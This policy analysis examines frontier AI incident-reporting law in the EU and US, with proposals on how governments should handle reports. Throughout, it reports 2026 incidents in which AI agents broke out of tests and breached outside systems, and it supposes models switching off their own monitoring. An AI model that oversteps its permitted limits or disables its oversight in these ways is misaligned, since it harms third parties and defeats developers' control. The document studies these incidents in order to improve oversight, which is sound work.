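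Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no investigation, and an investigation could end without finding that either company had broken the law.

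The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Several lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents, and The Next Web notes that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. The defence is strongest for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. It would be much weaker for any other model involved that was on the market at the time.

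The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 2(8) gives this reading a little support, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that begins in a closed environment and ends inside another company's servers has reached the real world. But the Act describes real-world testing as something a developer deliberately sets up, so an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

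The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could avoid part of this problem by treating the breaches as evidence of poor risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion for a model that was never sold would still be an obstacle. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

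The dispute affects remedies too. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this achieves little if the model has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He suggested examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept the commitments they made by signing the Code, including those to reassess risks after a serious incident and to report cyber incidents. This looks like a sensible place for the Commission to start. But if the companies win the dispute over the exemption, legislators will have to amend the Act to cover the stage at which most of these incidents happened.

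### Would GovAI's proposals have changed the outcome?

The most specific proposals for closing these gaps are the seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026. Kara observed that the public had learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

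A requirement to report near misses would have made the most difference in California. Hugging Face was actually breached, but the incident was a near miss of the mass-casualty events that SB 53 is about. The requirement could also have led OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, if it had noticed what its agents were doing. Officials would then have had reason, before the more serious attack, to ask how the company contained its agents.

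Extending the reporting rules to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use would largely settle the argument about the research exemption in the EU and make clear that developers must report such breaches. In California, this change alone would have made no difference, because the breach caused no injuries and so fell outside SB 53. OpenAI's proposed amendment therefore needed both its new definition of a serious incident and its extension to models in training.

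One proposal is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face breach led to investigations, but they were voluntary and limited in scope. Kara credited them with concrete lessons about building safer systems, but thought they left important questions unanswered. A compulsory inquiry would not have revealed the breach any sooner, since OpenAI had already announced it. It might have answered more of the questions, especially if the investigators could choose which records to examine. The visa applications would probably not have justified the expense of an inquiry.

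**An agent's actions should be easier to trace to its developer.** RubyGems' operator was removing malicious files in May, but outsiders did not publicly connect the episode with OpenAI until September. With reliable attribution, the operator could have contacted OpenAI within days. The same is true of the wiki and perhaps of the police tip. The Next Web noted that the EU's rules depend on the developer noticing an incident first, and reliable attribution would address that weakness. It is also the hardest of the seven recommendations to achieve, because an agent that has left its intended environment may no longer carry the marks its developer gave it.

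Reporting rules should specify which data developers must keep. Researchers and OpenAI disagreed about whether its agents had tried to exploit flaws at RubyGems. Complete records of what the agents did might have settled the matter, though OpenAI may have had good records and found them inconclusive. A record-keeping rule would be most useful for incidents that a company discovers late. When Anthropic found the police tip in September, it had to reconstruct events from July.

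Governments should test a safe harbour for early reports, which would shield a company from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly. OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, and this protection might have persuaded them to speak sooner. It would have had little effect in the United States, where they faced no penalty for failing to report. A company could also still face private claims. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over Hugging Face, and Hoefer warns that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. A safe harbour would need to limit how both courts and regulators can use the reports, and legislators may be reluctant to take evidence away from victims.

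**Governments should make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI's agents were involved in the wiki takeover, the RubyGems incident, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and the attack on Hugging Face within a few months. If officials had required a plan after the first of these and checked that OpenAI carried it out, some of the later ones might not have happened, assuming OpenAI knew about the first in time. Sharing lessons could have helped other developers too, since Anthropic and Google each found that a cybersecurity test had reached three real companies. The EU's rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, so an official who receives a confidential report cannot assume that the next company to run a similar test has heard about it.

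## The US federal government's requests for reports in 2026

In the United States, a private company must answer a government demand for information if a statute or regulation requires it to, or if it has agreed to by contract. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but an executive order binds companies only when it uses a power that Congress has granted, as Biden's did with the Defense Production Act. The Trump administration did not use such a power for most of its requests to AI developers in 2026. Developers often cooperated anyway, because the government controls other things they need, such as federal contracts and permission to export.

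| Date in 2026 | What officials wanted | Legal authority | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before partners get them | Executive order that cites no particular statute | None stated |
| 12 June | Restrictions on two Anthropic models | Export control law | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Early August | Participation in a testing framework | The June order | Not public |
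| 29 September | Outside audits and safeguards | A signed accord with no legal force | None stated |
| 9 October | Immediate disclosure and repair of incidents | None publicly identified | None specified |
| 15 October | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, through a process still to be designed | None publicly identified | None specified, but one official has threatened export controls |
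| 16 October | Use of recommended practices for handling incidents | Voluntary guidance | None |
| 12 November | Lighter penalties from federal agencies for companies that report | Advice to the agencies | None |

### Voluntary access and export controls

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials originally proposed 90 days of access, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Because the public usually gets a model after the partners do, the delay before general release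 could exceed 30 days.

The order gave officials a chance to test models but did not ask developers to report accidents. Officials were to use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models the order covered, so a model dangerous only in biology would presumably not be covered.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have gone further, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without one. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

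Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, probably because it could not check every customer's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

Export controls do have a statutory basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company is unlikely to get a quick ruling on whether an order was reasonable.

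The action against Anthropic showed other developers what the government could do, though it was not a demand for a report. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk-analysis company. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July.

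No law required OpenAI to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

Officials finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes many of the framework's details as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participants must report anything, or what happens to a company that does not take part. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework.

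The June order also led to a more limited form of information sharing. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities that AI had found, as described in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A hospital could use this information to fix its software, but officials would not learn from it that a developer had lost control of a model.

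### From the accord to the October demand

On 29 September, Trump announced another executive order and an accord with AI chief executives. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six frontier developers joined the accord and that officials might let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

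The signatories supported outside audits and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended behaviour by models, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggested it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety under existing consumer law, which applies whether or not a company signed.

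Trump then created a task force to oversee this work, CBS News reported on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

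The task force made its first demand five days later, on 9 October, just after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications that its model had submitted. The task force responded that all developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The following week, the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated".

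*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. But calling a request an obligation does not make it legally binding. Unless another law required disclosure, a company that did not report would have broken no law, and the government would have had no grounds to sue.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process for developers. This suggests that it had demanded reports before deciding how companies should submit them. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Including jailbreaks would make it much broader than the state laws. Users constantly find ways around safeguards, so Michael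 will need a severity threshold to keep the number of reports low enough for officials to read.

The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for the task force to decide how the government should handle AI. Members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. On 16 October the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published recommended practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. Hoefer notes that these are voluntary. A court might still use them in a lawsuit to judge whether a developer had been careless.

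Michael has been more explicit about the consequences of refusal. *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, in The Information, describes an interview in which he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government. The threat is credible after June, since Anthropic had lost sales of its best models for almost three weeks. It is also clumsy, because withdrawing a model over its developer's late report would punish every customer who relied on it, and officials would have to explain what the delay had to do with exports.

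### Leniency for companies that report

At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit penalties for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months, according to an anonymous official quoted by JRJ. The task force officials thought the existing standards for taking action against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Michael also described his work with AI companies on reporting norms.

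A well-designed reporting law would probably combine threats with leniency. But the task force had not announced the penalty for failing to report an incident, or exactly how developers would be rewarded for reporting one openly. A developer that found an incident in mid-November would have had to guess how each agency would respond to the advice.

The advice also does not stop customers, shareholders or state attorneys general from suing. Congress can offer companies more protection. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for instance, bars litigants from using a company's report to the government as evidence against it, and bars officials from releasing the report under freedom of information law.

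### Informal demands or a statute?

Speed is the best argument for the informal approach. The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure in a day, whereas Congress had passed no reporting law in the three years since Biden's order. Even after a statute passes, it can take years to have any effect. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed the 2022 cyber reporting law, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

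An informal system is also easier to change. If agents begin causing an unanticipated kind of harm, Michael can ask about it the same day. To change a binding regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Some secrecy is justified too, because a published benchmark for hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train models to score just below the threshold.

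Officials can keep a benchmark secret and still make public whether companies have to report, by when, and what happens if they do not. The 2024 proposal, for example, made deadlines public and kept answers confidential. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval process in June "opaque, almost vibes-based". Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as intervening with individual companies without clear rules.

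The informal approach also makes it hard to tell whether officials are treating companies equally. Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June, while OpenAI could launch to selected partners. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Michael, who is designing the reporting process, is a Pentagon official. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to send him a frank account of what went wrong.

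Similar doubts apply to the government's technical experts. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This could speed up the response to an emergency, but it could also make a technical finding about a company harder to separate from the president's opinion of that company.

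Informal demands can also disappear when the president changes or loses interest, as Biden's reporting scheme did, whereas a duty written into law lasts until Congress repeals it.

The informal approach makes sense as a stopgap, and officials were right to ask about incidents without waiting for Congress. It is much weaker as a permanent system because it depends on companies wanting to please the administration. Officials have little leverage over a developer that neither sells to the government nor needs its goodwill. After the summer's breakouts, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the think tank that had defended the legal basis of Biden's scheme, said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate.

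### The bills in Congress

Several proposals before Congress would create a federal reporting duty or something close to it.

| Proposal | What would trigger the duty | What else officials could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A critical safety incident, reportable within 72 hours | Temporarily restrict a model, subject to court review | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |
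| Great American AI Act | A critical safety incident, reportable within 15 days | Oversee independent verification organisations | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident involving a powerful AI system | Order a developer to slow or shut down a model | Announced 23 July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Starting to train a system above 10^26 operations | Require participation in a federal evaluation programme | Introduced in 2025 |

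The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from their earlier draft of the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix the main weakness in the state laws. It would require a developer to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have three days to report the hypothetical theft of weights described earlier, which no state law covers. The same would almost certainly apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

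The bill's definitions do not cover "loss of control". An agent that keeps running for two seconds after being told to stop might qualify, as might one that breaks into a bank's computer systems. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, could perhaps define the term by regulation. Without a definition, cautious companies would report trivial events and others would report almost nothing.

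The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. A well-funded start-up with no sales would not have to report these risks, because the definition requires both revenue and spending. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so could not extend the rules to an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

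The penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), while California's limit is $1 million for the whole violation. A company that files a report 30 days late could therefore be fined $30 million.

The bill would also give the government a formal way to do what it did to Anthropic in June. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, but an administration might still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

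The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face breach, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to report incidents and maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after events such as a loss of control, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). It would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

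The Senate's evaluation bill would require developers to join a federal testing programme for up to seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would let officials examine models before any harm occurred. But Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, warned that testing before release is not enough and urged Congress to add reports of harm that occurs afterwards.

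None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Should federal law replace the state rules?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called preemption. An executive order alone cannot preempt state laws, so states could keep enforcing their AI laws while the administration argued against them.

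The House's failed 2025 moratorium would have blocked enforcement of "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", according to the bill text quoted by Axios (2025). States could not have required reports, and the moratorium would not have created a federal requirement to replace theirs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to require transparency from developers.

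Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The list was to include any law that forced developers to disclose information in a way that violated the Constitution, such as its protection of free speech. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on this one.

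States went ahead with their own laws despite the December order. SB 53 took effect three weeks later, New York amended its law in March, and Illinois passed its own in the summer. The order may have discouraged other states, but it did not produce a federal replacement for these three laws.

The case for a single national rule is reasonable because frontier models are sold across the country, the dangers cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons expertise that the California and New York governments lack. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the provisions the three state laws share and then preempt those laws. The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

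The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets, although the word "new" could lead to disputes over whether existing laws survive. The bill would probably stop California from lowering its compute threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal penalties.

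The timing of federal preemption may matter more than the principle. Khan warned that Congress could preempt working state laws before a federal system was ready to replace them. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks, and gives officials six months to write several of the main regulations. If preemption began at enactment, California's framework requirement could lapse months before the federal one applied. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

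Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a weak reason to hurry, because the state laws already allow officials to accept equivalent federal reports. A federal minimum that let states require more would create some extra work for companies, but it would keep state reporting duties in place if a later Congress or president weakened the federal one.

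## How a government uses the reports

A report protects people only if officials understand it and act on it. They have to receive it securely, decide how urgent it is (triage), send it to people who can assess it, act, and pass on the lessons. Legislators have written detailed rules on when a report must arrive, but very few on how officials must handle it.

The official who opens the report does not have to be a scientist, because most of the urgency depends on whether anyone is in danger now, how many people can use the model, and whether the company can still undo what has happened. Officials have some time to respond if only employees can use a model with a dangerous ability, but almost none if the model's weights are on the internet.

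### An example: a model crosses a biology threshold

Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027 an American developer finishes testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gave 40 volunteers with some scientific training, but no experience of virology, a planning task that its experts consider a serious obstacle for an amateur. Half used the model with its safeguards switched off, and half used only the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model produced a plan the experts judged workable, compared with two of the 20 without it. That is a gap of 35 percentage points, and the company had set its threshold at 25 before the test.

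Employees already use the model, 25 outside organisations are testing a version with safeguards, and the launch is four weeks away. None of the laws described so far clearly requires a developer to report such a result within a day, so the example assumes a law with a 24-hour deadline. Without one, California might learn of the result from a quarterly summary, and the AI Office from a Model Report.

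| Deadline | Who needs to know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| One day (6 April) | Duty officer at the receiving agency | Ask who can use the model, whether anyone has got past its safeguards, and how the company protects the weights |
| One day | Government biosecurity specialist | Judge whether the task matches a real obstacle to making a weapon |
| One day | Security service | Warn the company about groups that may try to steal the model |
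| One day | Senior official or minister | Ask the company to suspend outside access, or order it to if the law allows |
| One week (12 April) | Government model testers | Repeat the most important tests and try to defeat the safeguards |
| One week | Public health officials | Review plans for detecting and treating an outbreak |
| One week | Companies that make DNA to order | Check customers and orders more carefully |
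| One week | Other frontier developers and close allies | Run a similar test on their own models, or on models used in their countries |
| One quarter (5 July) | Standards officials and legislators | Revise the recommended tests and decide whether the rules need to change |
| One quarter | The public | Read a summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker |

The specialist would notice that the result is uncertain. With so few volunteers, the true gap could be between about 10 and 60 percentage points, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Halving that range would take about 160 volunteers. Officials would probably have to act before they had a precise answer, but with a month until the launch, they would have time for some further testing.

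The people in the table need very different amounts of detail. A DNA company only needs to know that it should be more careful for a while, not which model or virus caused the concern. The government's testers need the full method and access to the model. Very few people need to read the nine workable plans.

A cyber threshold would call for a faster timetable than a biological one. Secrecy gives some protection against a biological threat, but it would delay the repair of a software flaw. If the model had found serious flaws in software that runs power stations, the software's maker would need the technical details on the first day, because only the maker can write the fix. Power companies should hear as soon as they can act to protect themselves, but a public warning before then could tell attackers where to look.

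### Who should see which information

Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments, rival developers and independent experts should receive different parts of what a developer knows.

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, data, computing power, planned training runs and uses of the model | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes, if they contribute too | Yes |
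| Safeguards, security standards and internal risk management | Yes | Yes, if they contribute too | Yes |

The division protects trade secrets, because a rival can learn from an incident report what went wrong without learning how the company designed or trained the model. Independent experts from universities and civil society would fill gaps in officials' knowledge and advise them on what to ask developers. Even within government, only some agencies might hear from a developer about a dangerous ability.

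In Kolt and colleagues' examples for biology, only governments would receive the list of biological data used in training and the results of general tests of scientific skill. All three groups would receive the methods and results of tests for dangerous abilities, along with the steps the company took to reduce the danger, such as leaving certain papers out of the training data.

Applied literally, this would give rivals too much information in the most dangerous cases. Other developers need to know how the company in the example designed its test and roughly what it found, so that they can test their own models, but they don't need the volunteers' plans. According to the proposal, attackers could intercept a report or its intended readers could misuse it. That risk is a good reason to keep the most dangerous details from most officials too.

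Requiring developers to contribute information before they receive any is meant to attract companies to a voluntary scheme and stop others from benefiting without contributing. The requirement makes less sense for urgent warnings, because a developer that refuses to take part may be the one that most needs them. Under a compulsory scheme, every domestic developer would contribute anyway, so the requirement would mainly affect foreign companies.

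According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. In late 2026 it was hard to find a recipient with all of these. UK AISI had the technical staff but no authority over developers. Cal OES had a legal right to receive reports, but its experience was mostly with fires, floods and earthquakes. The EU's AI Office came closest to meeting all the requirements, at least on paper.

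### A plan for threats to national security

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a more forceful scheme. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Under his plan, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training to find and exploit software flaws, and support this with an uplift trial.

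The developer would then have to report any event that weakened one of its claims, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Ortega argues that this is easier to apply than a general test of whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm, because the developer has already done much of the thinking. The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event, through an emergency phone line or a short form.

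Ortega gives the example of an attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails tailored to the grid's employees. The developer's national security case assumed that nobody could defeat the model's safeguards, so it has to report the misuse. Six hours later, it calls the agency to explain what it knows about the attacker and what access it has already blocked. The agency warns the grid company and gives the attacker's internet addresses to the police.

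Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency starts looking for the cause. It can demand full records of the attacker's use of the model, including the model's written reasoning, and access to the model itself. Investigators find a new jailbreak that got past the filter. The agency then orders every developer that had overlooked this kind of attack to amend its national security case. It also turns the jailbreak into a set of tests that developers must run before future releases.

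Ortega modelled these powers on older industries. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator of an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on how serious it is. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes. In aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another writes new rules.

The plan has three weaknesses. First, a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency check that each case at least covers the main threats. Second, the definition could produce far too many reports, since every new jailbreak arguably weakens a claim that safeguards are reliable. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to later research. Third, the plan covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which happened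 during testing, or to the biology result above. Ortega thought developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and the incidents of 2026 are a strong argument for requiring them to do so.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the problem and repairing the damage, and the developer normally leads it.

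The distinction is useful because each activity needs different people. An agency could have an excellent portal for receiving reports but nobody on duty who can help contain an attack. The Forum sensibly recommends building the capacity to respond, with designated staff and clear procedures, alongside the duty to report.

However, the Forum represents developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and some of its other recommendations would suit them. It thinks voluntary sharing is generally better than compulsory reporting for near misses and early warning signs. It also wants companies to help define which incidents must be reported, and wants deadlines to allow time for a thorough analysis.

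Events since the brief came out in May have weakened the case for relying on voluntary reporting of near misses. The Forum says its members' March 2025 agreement to warn each other has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, and the agreement may well have prevented some incidents. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, four of the six members disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments in the agreement.

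Phased reporting, as in the EU, would address most of the Forum's concern about deadlines. The Forum also worries that a company might stop warning its competitors if doing so triggered a legal duty to report. A law can avoid this by making the duty depend on the event itself, whether or not the company has told anyone else.

### What officials can do with good reports

Besides warning people in danger, reports help government testers decide what to test. A team with three weeks to test a model cannot examine everything. If a developer reports that its model's successful cyberattacks all came near the end of a 24-hour limit, testers can give the model 72 hours. If it reports a weakness in its biology safeguards, testers can start there.

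Officials who receive reports from every developer can also see patterns that no single company can. If six developers each had a 20% chance per quarter of catching a model switching off its own monitoring, each would see this less than once a year on average and might dismiss it as a fluke. An agency that received all the reports would see about five cases a year. If four of them came from one company, the agency could ask what was different about that company's training.

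Comparisons like this work only if companies describe events in the same way. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase report that the two main public collections of AI incidents classify harm so differently that researchers cannot easily combine them. They also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend a common set of minimum information, with additions for particular fields, and an independent board to investigate the causes of major incidents.

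Reports can also give legislators better evidence for new rules. Ortega describes how a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led the US regulator to start a research programme and, in 1980, to adopt new fire safety rules. Five years is too long for frontier AI, where developers often replace a model within months. Officials could instead update their recommended tests every quarter and reserve statutes for lessons that seem likely to last.

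### When officials can only ask

Suppose the company in the biology example decides after a week that its safeguards are good enough and keeps its launch date, but the government's testers disagree. What happens next depends almost entirely on which government it is.

Cal OES cannot stop a model's launch or demand the model for testing. UK AISI can test whatever the company gives it, but cannot require a delay. The AI Office can demand information and restrict a model on the EU market, though companies may dispute its powers before a model goes on sale. Officials in Washington might threaten export controls, as Emil Michael of the White House task force did in his interview with The Information, but they have no ordinary procedure for ordering a delay on safety grounds.

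An official without these powers can still prepare hospitals, warn DNA companies and tell legislators that the law is inadequate. These steps reduce the damage from a dangerous release but don't prevent it. The company could also truthfully tell the public that it had informed the government, which might make the launch sound safer than it was.

Companies may be less candid with an office that can block their products, so Wei and Heim's idea of separating learning from accountability could help here too. One office would receive and analyse reports, and refer only the most serious to an authority that can restrict a model. The receiving office would need clear criteria for these referrals so that companies know which facts might delay a launch.

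### Staff, money and independence

The US federal government's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

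The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence that at least one developer wants to deal with competent officials.

The Associated Press story also covers the informal reporting to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an earlier, more detailed account, which said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

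Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

The centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder to judge which effect is stronger. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. If it still published its test results, outsiders could at least notice when its conclusions became less critical or it stopped examining certain companies. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation, with sensitive details removed, and give its director a fixed term. These changes would protect the centre's independence more than moving its staff back to the Commerce Department.

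### Spies and public records

The 2023 warning that government records would attract thieves applies especially to an agency that collects reports from every frontier developer, because the agency holds a list of the industry's weakest safeguards. A company may protect its files better than a small agency does, so a reporting requirement can make some secrets less safe.

Officials can limit the damage by collecting less. The first notice in the biology example could give the company's name, the type of threat and a person to call, but leave out the test results. A specialist could then read the details at the company's offices or on a classified network. This is less convenient than email, and state officials without security clearances might not be able to read the most sensitive material.

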